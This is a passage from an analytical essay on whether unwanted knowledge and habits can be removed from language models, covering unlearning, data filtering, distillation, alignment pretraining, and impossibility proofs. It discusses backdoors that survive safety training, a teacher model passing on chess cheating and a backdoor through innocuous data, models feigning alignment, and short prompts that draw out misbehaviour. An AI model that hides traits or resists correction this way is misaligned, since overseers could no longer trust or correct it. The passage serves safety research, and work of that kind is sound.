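At the larger size, the DETER model needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning to learn medicine as the model trained on filtered documents. DETER left predictions on general text almost unchanged but made those on biology somewhat worse. If the filtered model counts as one that was never taught medicine, then the DETER model is harder to teach than a model that never learned it, which is more than erasure requires.

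Even so, every method in the table failed within Glarou and Jaggi's budget of 2.09 million tokens, which is 0.01% of the model's pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had resisted more than a hundred times as many tokens. The two studies differ in model size and subject, but the measure probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialised questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which may improve quickly as the model picks up their style. Consistent with this, the larger DETER models still did worse on medical questions than the filtered models did, long after they had caught up with the unfiltered models on papers. A claim that a model resists relearning therefore needs to state the training budget and how relearning was measured.

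The success may not carry over to other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that relatively little further training could reverse the effects of filtering in models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text.

### Methods that start from a trained model

Filtering and DETER do not help a developer whose finished model already has the unwanted knowledge. Two other methods start from such a model.

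In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) guess that edits are so fragile because unlearning a whole set of facts at once may create a single mechanism that suppresses all of them, so that relearning a few facts switches it off for the rest. Their method tries to create several separate mechanisms by dividing the facts into groups, say A, B and C. It first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three.

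Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with WMDP questions, where guessing gives about 25%. Retraining on group C raised accuracy on group A to 43% after ordinary RMU, but to only 26% after layered RMU. Layering did not protect in the other direction. When the team retrained the models on group A, accuracy on group C reached 45% after ordinary RMU and 50% after layered RMU. Someone who had the group A facts could therefore recover more from the layered version than from the ordinary one.

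Another form of retraining on group C raised the 26% to 36%, still well below the 50% that the same retraining reached with ordinary RMU. The method also takes more computation and careful tuning at every stage, and it gets harder to use with more groups because the model has to distinguish every pair of them. According to Qian and colleagues' explanation, it adds more layers of suppression, so the knowledge is harder to recover but is still in the weights.

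Lee and colleagues took a more drastic approach. Their Korean experiment had suggested that fast relearning came from the old weights, but it relied on an ideal English-only model to copy, which developers don't have in practice. So they applied ordinary unlearning to the original model, then trained a new model from random weights to imitate the result. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation.

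The method worked well in small models. After ordinary unlearning, the original models quickly relearned Korean, or multiplication and division. The fresh copies took much longer, and some learned almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. But the copies were only as good as the models they imitated. On the arithmetic task, the model unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, compared with 80% for a better unlearning method, and its copy was also less resistant to relearning.

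Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly. If $\theta_u$ are the weights after unlearning and $N$ is random noise, the copy starts from

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to wipe out, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. At $\alpha=0$ the copy is the edited model, and at $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is a new one, with no sharp boundary between editing a model and replacing it. Between these settings, more damage generally increased resistance but also required more training to repair.

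The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, which Google had pretrained. The method made the unlearning more durable, but it lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance of resistance and damage. Lee and colleagues think they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They may be right, but they did not run the longer training needed to check.

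### The cost of prevention and of removal

Filtering adds little computation for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% as much computation as the training itself. Filtering took a larger share of machine time. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or roughly 2,900 GPU hours, while Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, give a figure of about 20,000 GPU hours for a training run of the same size. But a developer can use the same filtered data for many models.

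A developer who already has a finished model would need another full training run to use filtering. That takes slightly more compute than $K_{\text{retrain}}$, so filtering fails the earlier criterion for any $\kappa$ below 1. Distillation after unlearning takes 60–80% of the compute of retraining at the strongest setting that Lee and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning methods such as RMU and circuit breaking need far less compute than either, which is the main reason people keep trying to improve them.

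Filtering also requires checking the entire training set, whereas Lee and colleagues needed labels for only 0.01% of theirs, because the unlearned teacher determined what the copy would learn from the rest. Needing fewer labels could matter more than the saving in computation if the unwanted material is hard to recognise.

*Deep Ignorance* shows that a known method can produce a useful language model that resists relearning for more than a few hundred steps, at least for specialised knowledge in a model of 6.9 billion weights. This refutes a claim someone might have made in early 2025, that no known method could do so. The new results do not refute the more limited claim that no known method could do this to a finished model for a tenth of the cost of retraining. Filtering has no bearing on that claim, because it removes nothing from an existing model. Layered unlearning weakens it a little,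 and distillation exceeds the cost limit at the settings that worked best.

The repeated failure of editing may still reveal something about how models store knowledge. Rathi and Radford conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, and Lee and colleagues' experiments with fresh copies support the idea that the old weights are the problem. But neither finding rules out an edit that takes little compute and that nobody has thought of yet.

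### From knowledge to dispositions

A filter also needs the unwanted behaviour to have a recognisable cause in the data. Even for medicine, which has its own vocabulary, Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they deliberately added more errors, the filter quickly became less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also removed useful text. OpenAI could find goblin-filled answers by searching for creature words, but a reward that favoured such answers would soon have produced new ones. Flattery and deception have no vocabulary of their own, and a story about a liar may teach a model to recognise lies as well as to tell them.

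O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but works poorly for general tendencies. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, expect their results to extend to misalignment, but their experiments dealt only with medicine.

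In a closer case, Tice and colleagues tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contain many descriptions of badly behaved AI, from science fiction to AI safety research. They trained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and tested them on thousands of short scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, on topics including deception, flattery and seeking power. One model was trained on ordinary data, another on data with most discussion of AI removed, and a third on ordinary data plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well.

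| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Combining the two added little once the models had been through the usual later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. After that training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model with added examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This is direct evidence that pretraining data can influence dispositions and that the influence can persist through later training.

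The good examples also worked when added late in training. Tice and colleagues took a model that had finished pretraining and trained it on another billion tokens, about 0.2% of the original training. Half of these tokens came from invented documents. After the usual later training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen such documents throughout. Unlike filtering, this counts as a removal attempt, and it takes far less compute than distillation. The method reduces a tendency, but the result doesn't show whether the old tendency is still in the weights.

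The evidence on durability is mixed. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on over 700 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of misaligned choices barely changed. But that was true of all the models, including the ordinary one, so this fine-tuning may not have tested whether the effect of the added examples lasts. All the models developed emergent misalignment when fine-tuned on narrow bad advice, whatever their pretraining. Neither result shows durability comparable to that of the filtered models, which withstood extensive fine-tuning on the biology missing from their training data.

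The test is also fairly easy. The models pick the better of two written options, which is very different from being honest when a lie would help to finish a task. Tice and colleagues say their models are too weak for more realistic tests. They were also able to do only one training run for each kind of data.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may be harder to trace to particular data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages of training in several open models. Much of it was present by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and later training on human preferences often added little or nothing. A developer who cleaned up only the preference data could miss most of the cause.

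*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to remove sycophancy by filtering preference data. The method scores each example by how closely it matches the change in the model's internal activity during preference training. In earlier work on a different unwanted behaviour, removing the 30,000 highest-scoring examples had eliminated 63% of the behaviour. For sycophancy, removing 60,000 examples made no difference. The researchers conclude that the cause is spread thinly over the data. The earlier success is a positive control, because it shows that the method can work, but the method may be worse at finding the causes of sycophancy. The result shows only that one way of choosing what to filter failed.

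Distillation doesn't require anyone to find the cause of an unwanted behaviour, but it can pass dispositions from one model to another through data that appear unrelated to them. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on number sequences written by a teacher model they had steered towards cheating at chess. The student then cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% without this training. In a separate experiment, part of a backdoor passed from teacher to student in a similar way. How much carried over depended heavily on the set-up. These teachers also still had the traits, whereas Lee and colleagues' teachers had already gone through unlearning. A developer who wanted to distil away a habit of deception would need to find out whether a teacher that has merely stopped showing the habit can still pass it on.

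## How far repeated failure should move belief

Suppose a developer tries five ways of removing a goblin habit from a finished model, each for at most a tenth of the cost of retraining, and all five fail. The developer should now be less confident that there is a method that works within that budget. How much less confident depends on how likely the five attempts were to succeed if such a method exists.

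Let $p$ be the probability, before any attempt, that some method within the budget works. Let $s$ be the chance that one attempt finds such a method if it exists. If a method exists and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-s)^k$. If no method exists, they are certain to fail. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

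$$P(\text{a method exists}\mid k\text{ failures})=\frac{p(1-s)^k}{p(1-s)^k+1-p}.$$

If $p=0.8$, $s=0.3$ and $k=5$, the chance of five failures when a method exists is $0.7^5$, or about 0.168, so the probability that one exists falls from 0.8 to $0.134/(0.134+0.2)$, or about 0.40. A developer who began fairly optimistic should now think it more likely than not that no method within the budget works.

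Now suppose the five attempts share one weakness, so that either all of them would work or none would. If the first fails, the other four will too, so five failures provide no more evidence than one. The probability then falls only to $0.56/(0.56+0.2)$, about 0.74. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured $p$ or $s$ for a goblin habit.

### What the attempts could have found

Suppose the developer has a 50% chance of picking a kind of method that can work, a 75% chance of then finding good settings for it, and an 80% chance that the final test detects the success. Then $s$ is the product of these, 0.3. More effort mostly improves the odds of finding good settings, but a poor test can cancel much of that gain. If the test has the 22.6% power of Kaur's underpowered example, $s$ drops to about 0.085, and five independent failures leave the probability at 72%.

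The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on a similar idea. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she argues that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. She calls that probability the severity of the test. In an earlier chapter, *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (2004), she applies this to negative results, arguing that failing to detect an error is a good indication that it is absent only if the test would very probably have detected it.

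A successful removal would disprove the claim that no method works. If a working method exists and each attempt has a chance $s=0.3$ of succeeding, five independent attempts would produce at least one success with probability $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. If the five attempts are so similar that they all succeed or fail together, that probability is only 30%. An attempt with a fatal bug in its code can't succeed, so repeating it adds no evidence. A positive control helps to rule out such a bug.

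The statistician Jerzy Neyman gave a detection probability above 95% as an example of what would let a negative result count as confirmation (cited in Mayo and Spanos, 2006, *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*). Reaching that severity at $s=0.3$ takes nine independent attempts.

Severity is not the probability that a claim is true, and Mayo's approach does not use prior probabilities such as $p$. The difference can matter a lot, because the same nine failures can support very different probabilities. After them, a developer who started at $p=0.8$ should put the chance that a method exists at 14%, and one who started at $p=0.99$ should put it at 80%.

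Mayo and Spanos also describe a mistake that is easy to make with failed removals. In their example, a test checks whether an average is above 12, and a sample has to average at least 12.4 to count as significant. The sample averages 12.3, and someone concludes that the true average is at most 12.1. But if the true average were exactly 12.1, samples would average more than 12.3 only 16% of the time, so the severity of that conclusion is only 0.16. The same data support the weaker conclusion that the true average is at most 13 with a severity of 0.9997.

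Five failed attempts to remove a behaviour are good evidence that no easy method exists, but poor evidence that no method exists at all. If half of all attempts would find a particular method, five independent attempts would have a 97% chance of finding it. If only one attempt in fifty would find it, the chance would be about 10%.

Failed attempts are still some evidence, despite the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the slogan cannot be literally true and that, read charitably, it means absence of evidence is usually not *much* evidence of absence. The formula supports his view. A failure lowers the probability whenever $s$ is above zero and $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, but at $s=0.01$ one failure lowers it only from 80% to 79.8%.

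*Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens, 2008) offers another reading, that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. Whether evidence counts as objective in this sense depends on whether the probabilities involved are objective. That is a fair worry about removal attempts, because $s$ is largely a matter of judgement, and two competent researchers could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten.

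In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to judging absence of evidence only by how strongly one expected to find it. Scientists who study the distant past argue from missing traces, even though they rarely have a high chance of finding any particular trace. Brewer thinks this is justified because these arguments give them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Similarly, a failed removal with a low $s$ can be useful if it leads someone to find out why the method failed.

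### Attempts that fail together

The weakest part of the calculation is probably the assumption that the attempts are independent. The three kinds of safety training in *Sleeper Agents* all left out the trigger, so they may all have failed for that reason. In the Llama replication, pirate answers often worked, so further attempts with ordinary answers would have been a poor guide to what was possible.

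*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) looks for weaknesses shared by seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. It considers seven conditions under which the techniques might fail, such as a model learning early in training to feign good behaviour. Three of the techniques take few extra resources to add to current training: reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. By Dung and Mai's assessment, all three could fail under the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways. The exception is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

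Dung and Mai consider developers who stack several protections and hope that at least one holds. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time. Correlation therefore makes it riskier to rely on many protections. It also makes a string of failed removal attempts weaker evidence that removal is impossible, because the failures may share a cause. Dung and Mai reached their ratings by argument, not by experiment, and call the analysis exploratory. They also assessed alignment techniques in general, so their work shows that correlated failure is plausible for removal attempts but does not establish how strong the correlation is.

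The search for Air France Flight 447 had the same problem. After the plane disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, searchers listened for its underwater beacons and heard nothing. According to *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), the search would very likely have detected working beacons, but a correct analysis also had to allow for the possibility that the beacons had failed. If they had, another search for their signal would also have found nothing, however careful it was.

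After two years of failing to find the wreck of Air France Flight 447, French investigators asked for a probability map that took the earlier searches into account. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they made one with Bayesian methods. The map guided the third year's search, which found the wreck after one week of searching under water. The earlier failures had helped to show where to look next, but they could not suggest that the wreck did not exist, because it had to be somewhere, whereas a method of removing unwanted model behaviour that needs few resources might not exist.

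Partial correlation can go into the formula too. Let $c$ be the chance that, if a working method exists, it is of a kind that none of the attempts has tried, and let $r$ be the chance that an attempt finds it otherwise. The probability of $k$ failures when a method exists is then

$$c+(1-c)(1-r)^k.$$

Let $p$ be the prior probability that a removal method exists, and $c$ the probability that one kind of attempt would always fail even if a method exists. If a method exists, the probability that every attempt of that kind fails never falls below $c$. With $p=0.8$ and $c=0.5$, the probability that a method exists therefore cannot fall below $0.4/(0.4+0.2)$, or 67%, no matter how many times people repeat the same kind of attempt.

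### The no alternatives argument

Scientists sometimes trust a theory partly because nobody has found another that fits the facts. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* that this can be reasonable. Their main examples come from physics, where scientists may be unable to test a theory such as string theory directly.

Their proof links the failed search to the theory through the unknown number of alternatives. It assumes that

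- once that number is known, the failed search says nothing more about the theory;
- the number of alternatives is independent of how difficult the problem is for the people working on it;
- a search is no more likely to fail when there are more alternatives, and no less likely to fail when the problem is harder;
- the theory is no more likely to be right when there are more alternatives.

A final assumption rules out cases where the number of alternatives is already certain or makes no difference. Let $T$ mean that the theory fits all past and future observations, and $F$ that the search has failed. Write $y_i$ for the probability of $i$ alternatives, $d_j$ for the probability of difficulty $j$, $t_i$ for the chance of $T$ with $i$ alternatives, and $f_{ij}$ for the chance of $F$ with $i$ alternatives at difficulty $j$. Dawid and colleagues show that

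$$P(T,F)-P(T)P(F)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j,k}d_j\,y_i\,y_k\,(t_i-t_k)(f_{ij}-f_{kj}).$$

With fewer alternatives, the theory is at least as likely to be right and the search is at least as likely to fail. The two brackets therefore never have opposite signs, and the final assumption makes at least one term positive. The sum is positive, so the failure makes the theory more probable.

For the goblin habit, the "theory" could be that only retraining will remove it, and the alternatives would be working methods short of retraining. The theory is true exactly when no such methods exist, which makes the formula at the start a simple version of the theorem. The second assumption looks doubtful here, because if few methods can remove a habit, a working one is probably also hard to find. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, identifies the same assumption and proves a more general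 theorem.

Dawid and colleagues point out that a search can also fail because the problem is too hard for present science. The failure may even support that explanation more than it supports the theory. To apply this to removal, suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that a working method would be fairly easy to find ($s=0.3$) or very hard to find ($s=0.02$). The table compares this case with the two earlier ones, all starting from $p=0.8$.

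| Assumption about the attempts | After 1 failure | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, $s=0.3$ | 74% | 40% | 0.3% |
| Half a chance that the working method is of an untried kind, otherwise $r=0.6$ | 74% | 67% | 67% |
| Independent, $s$ equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.02 | 77% | 68% | 57% |

Twenty failures are close to conclusive under the first assumption, but under the third they mainly show that a method, if one exists, is hard to find.

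Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, argues that the theorem begs the question, because it cannot persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without direct evidence. This objection matters less for removal, where a failed attempt directly tests the claim that nothing works. Tushar Menon made a more relevant criticism, arguing that the effect is significant only for implausibly chosen prior probabilities. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the required priors are plausible in a successful research field. In a post on Oxford University Press's blog, Dawid and colleagues accept that the support may be negligible and depends heavily on context.

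They suggest basing the priors on a field's record with similar problems. The record on removal is short, but it doesn't favour pessimism. FTPO succeeded where earlier methods had failed, and so did data filtering, for models not yet trained. This suggests that "nobody has found a way" is weaker evidence here than in a field where such impressions have usually proved correct.

### Which results people publish

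The calculations so far assume that readers see every attempt. Mayo warns that selecting results can destroy the severity of a test. Suppose a team studies 20 behaviours, all of them removable, and makes five independent attempts on each with $s=0.3$. On average, about three behaviours will survive all five attempts, and the chance that at least one does is 97%. If the team writes only about a survivor, readers see five failures and no successes.

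Mayo's complaint about Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses, is that they take no account of this kind of selection. The formula for repeated failure has the same flaw if one simply counts published papers. One repair is to include the chance of publication. Let $a$ be the chance that a failure gets into print and $b$ the chance that a success does. If a method exists, the probability that a published result is a failure is

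$$\frac{(1-s)a}{(1-s)a+sb},$$

and this replaces $1-s$. With $p=0.8$ and $s=0.3$, five published failures and no published success lower the probability to 40% if $a=b$. If failures are three times as likely to appear, it falls only to 67%. If successes are three times as likely to appear, it falls to 6%, because a success would probably have become known.

Both kinds of selection probably affect research on removal. A striking failure on a model trained to deceive is easy to publish, and so is a new method that beats the old ones. A developer who removes a verbal tic with an afternoon of ordinary fine-tuning has little reason to write a paper about it, and neither does a student whose new method did nothing. Leaving out the easy successes makes removal look harder than it is, while leaving out the failed methods makes it look easier. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a count of papers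 is weak evidence of how hard removal is. Mayo calls for researchers to report failures instead of leaving them unpublished, but routine successes need reporting just as much.

### The argument from lack of progress

Pessimists can make a good case without a proof. Many capable people have worked for years on making AI systems behave as intended, and they still have no agreed path to a solution. Dung and Mai cite the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which concluded that no current method reliably prevented even overtly unsafe outputs. Apparent solutions also tend to uncover new problems, such as models quickly relearning removed behaviour or misbehaving only when given a certain cue. One would expect this if the difficulty were fundamental.

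History offers some support for treating repeated failure as evidence. Leonardo da Vinci mocked the seekers of perpetual motion in the 1490s, about 350 years before physicists established the conservation of energy. He had no proof that their machines were impossible, but he was right, and the long record of failures was a sensible reason to doubt the next machine.

Optimists reply that work on removal has been brief and narrow. *Sleeper Agents* appeared in 2024 and the first reports of emergent misalignment in 2025. Most attempts have fine-tuned a finished model at a small fraction of the cost of training it. Optimists also argue that methods keep changing, so failures with old ones are weak evidence about new ones. But models change too, and an optimist who dismisses old failures because of such changes should be equally wary of old successes.

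Much of the disagreement is about $s$, the chance that the work so far would have found a method if one existed. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist both start with a probability of $p=0.8$ that a method exists. If the pessimist puts $s$ at 90%, repeated failure should lower that probability to 29%. If the optimist puts $s$ at 30%, it should fall only to 74%. The optimist's figure seems closer to the truth for backdoors and emergent misalignment, because researchers have tried few kinds of method on them. The pessimist has a stronger case on edits that take little compute and permanently remove knowledge from a trained model, where many teams have tried and failed.

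Perpetual motion is also an imperfect comparison, because nobody has ever built a working machine, however much they spent, while retraining a model without the cause of an unwanted behaviour usually removes the behaviour.

Even after people have tried and failed at something for a long time and in varied ways, a new kind of searcher may succeed. In the 3SUM problem, a computer has to decide whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. Simple methods take about $n^2$ steps, and for decades computer scientists assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption, with an exponent of 3, about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. They had proved neither assumption, but relied on both to argue that many other problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly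 Subcubic APSP*. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), an internal model at Anthropic had produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened.

One such case does not show that assumptions of this sort are usually wrong, because the ones that hold up don't get reported. The new exponents, 1.9992 and 2.9995, are also only slightly lower than the old ones. They disprove the claim that no method could beat the old exponents, but the weaker claim that nobody would soon make these calculations dramatically faster has not been disproved so far.

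## What proofs about training and unlearning rule out

Unlike failed attempts, an impossibility proof can rule out methods that nobody has tried. It needs a precisely defined goal and class of procedures, a list of assumptions, and a derivation showing that no procedure in the class reaches the goal when those assumptions hold.

A toy proof shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a model has two networks that share no weights, one for cooking questions and one for coding questions, and it mentions a goblin in one in fifty coding answers. The goal is to lower that rate to one in a thousand. The proof covers the class of training methods that use only cooking answers and change each weight according to its effect on the error in those answers. The coding network's weights have no effect on cooking answers, so training never changes them, and the goblin rate on coding questions stays at one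 in fifty however long the training runs.

This proof is correct but does not apply to GPT-5.5 if, like other language models, it uses many of the same weights for both subjects. The class also excludes training with weight decay, which many developers use. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the weight affects the error, so it would change the coding network.

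In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed dozens of impossibility theorems and found that some are too specific to be widely useful or rest on unstated assumptions. They also concluded that a large group of theorems about the limits of logical deduction rules out 100% guarantees of security. Those theorems don't rule out a 99.99% guarantee. Similarly, several proofs about language models rule out a guarantee that something will never happen, but not a guarantee that it will happen very rarely.

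### Training that only reweights answers

Developers often train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for drifting away from the model they started with, called the reference. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the reference gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for that answer, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. The model that strikes the best balance is

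$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The exponential of any number is positive. An answer that was possible before training therefore remains possible afterwards, however low its reward.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, prove this observation as a general theorem. They call a training procedure support-preserving if it never lowers a positive probability to zero. The definition covers reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO, as long as no step sets a probability to exactly zero. If a model has some chance of giving a harmful answer to a prompt, it still has some chance after any such training. The proof uses only the fact that multiplying positive probabilities by positive factors and adding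 them up gives a positive total.

A worked case shows how little this excludes. Suppose the reference mentions a goblin in 1% of its answers, and the reward for those answers is 5 lower than for all the others. With $\beta=1$, the new goblin rate is

$$\frac{0.01\,e^{-5}}{0.01\,e^{-5}+0.99}\approx 0.00007,$$

or about one answer in 15,000. A developer who wants at most one goblin per thousand answers would have needed a reward gap of only 2.3. If the developer weakens the penalty to $\beta=0.1$ and keeps the gap at 5, the rate falls to about $2\times10^{-24}$. A service that gives a billion answers a day would then wait more than a trillion years, on average, for its next goblin. (A weaker penalty also lets the model drift further in other ways, so it may cause more collateral damage.)

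The goal in this theorem is a probability of exactly zero, which even retraining from scratch would not reach. The last step of a standard language model gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability, so a model that had never seen the word "goblin" could still produce it by chance. Proving that removal can't reach zero is therefore a weak argument against removal.

The way to avoid this is to set some probabilities to zero. Dutt and colleagues define an "ideal eliminator" that gives every harmful answer zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the harmless answers unchanged. This is easy for a single word, because a short program can block "goblin" whenever the model is about to write it, but the program would also block the word in an answer about folklore. Recognising every needless use of the word, or every harmful answer, is much harder than deleting one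 after recognising it.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because it describes the ideal result of training, with the reward applied to every prompt. A real training run covers a limited set of prompts, and the models in *Conditional misalignment* misbehaved much more often when a prompt contained a cue missing from the corrective data. The figure of 0.00007 is therefore a fair guide only for prompts on which the training had its intended effect.

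Dutt and colleagues also argue that a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times cannot reduce harm below a "harm floor". They tested this by giving models prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and having a filter pick the least risky of several samples. With Nemotron-3-Super, which has 120 billion weights, the share of harmful answers fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. With a small Llama model, it fell from 42% to 28% and then 26%.

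The theorem cannot explain a floor of 9%, since a rate of $2\times10^{-24}$ would satisfy it equally well. A simpler explanation is that the filter judged risk by keywords and missed harmful answers that didn't contain them. The rates were also still falling at 64 queries. A filter that must return one of its samples will let a harmful answer through when all of them are harmful, but a filter that can return a stock refusal instead has no such limit. Dutt and colleagues say they do not claim that alignment is impossible.

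### A badly behaved part inside the model

A behaviour that almost never appears on ordinary prompts might still appear on an unusual one. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the worst prompt that a model could receive. They assume that the probabilities a model gives to texts are a mixture,

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,$$

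as though one of two authors wrote each text from start to finish, a badly behaved one with probability $\alpha$ and a well-behaved one otherwise. Every sentence has a score between $-1$ for very bad behaviour and $+1$ for very good. The theorem uses three more quantities:

- $\gamma$ is a negative number, and the bad author's average score is at most $\gamma$ after any prompt whatever.
- $\beta$ measures how easy it is to tell the authors apart. Each further sentence by the bad author raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of that author by more than $\beta$ on average. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the reward formula.)
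- $\varepsilon$ is how close the whole model's average score should come to $\gamma$.

Under these assumptions, there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. The logarithms are natural ones.

The result follows from Bayes' theorem. A prompt $s$ acts as evidence about which author is at work, and the odds in favour of the bad one become

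$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

The second fraction can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, while $\alpha$ sets only its initial value. Making $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller therefore adds $(\log 1000)/\beta \approx 6.9/\beta$ sentences to the prompt.

From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives a length of between one and seven sentences, even though an $\alpha$ in this range is smaller than one in sixty million. The thousandfold cut in $\alpha$ adds 1.4 sentences at $\beta=5$ and about a third of a sentence at $\beta=20$. To reach 100 sentences at $\beta=5$, a developer would have to reduce $\alpha$ to about $10^{-215}$. Sampling 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only $4.6/\beta$ sentences, no more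 than a small cut in $\alpha$ does.

If the assumptions hold, making the bad part rarer without eliminating it is nearly useless. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training might even make things worse. Their estimate of $\beta$ was about five times as high for a Llama chat model as for its version before alignment training. A fivefold rise in $\beta$ cuts the length of the prompt to a fifth, which could outweigh a large drop in $\alpha$.

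The mixture assumption is the weak point of the argument. Wolf and colleagues note that any model can be written as a mixture, because its training texts came from sources that can be sorted into two groups. But the theorem also requires the bad part to stay bad after every prompt, and to remain distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes.

Some unwanted behaviours don't have this structure. Suppose a model mentions a goblin in 1% of its sentences, purely at random and regardless of the text so far. No prompt can change that rate, and the model can't contain a hidden author who mentions a goblin in every sentence. If it did, and that author had weight $\alpha$, the model would give a text with ten goblin sentences in a row a probability of at least $\alpha$. It actually gives such a text a probability of $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$, so $\alpha$ can be no larger than that.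 Longer texts push the limit towards zero, so $\alpha$ must be 0. The paper's abstract extends the result to any behaviour with a finite probability "within the limits of this framework", and the random goblins lie outside those limits.

Real language models are not like that either, because they tend to continue in the manner of the text they have been given. Wolf and colleagues could not extract a bad part from a real model, so they instead used a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that they had fine-tuned to express disagreeable attitudes. From it they estimated that about three sentences would be enough to make the original chat model misbehave, and it did start to misbehave at about that length. This is decent evidence that the mixture is a useful approximation for one older model and this kind of attitude, but it does not show that every unwanted behaviour comes from a persistent part of the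 mixture.

Even where the approximation is good, the theorem does not apply if a developer removes the bad part completely, so that $\alpha=0$, or makes it hard to distinguish from the rest of the model. The theorem also does not cover separate checks on the prompt or the answer, or methods that steer the model's internal activity while it runs, which Wolf and colleagues recommend exploring. A developer who wants a low goblin rate on ordinary coding questions can achieve it with $\alpha$ still above zero, because the theorem concerns only the worst prompt.

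### Matching a retrained model after training in stages

A stricter goal is for the treated model to behave like one retrained without the unwanted data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the data to be forgotten. A gradient shows how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. Gradient ascent and NPO are both local. Such methods are popular because the computation they need doesn't grow with the rest of the training data, which the developer may no longer have.

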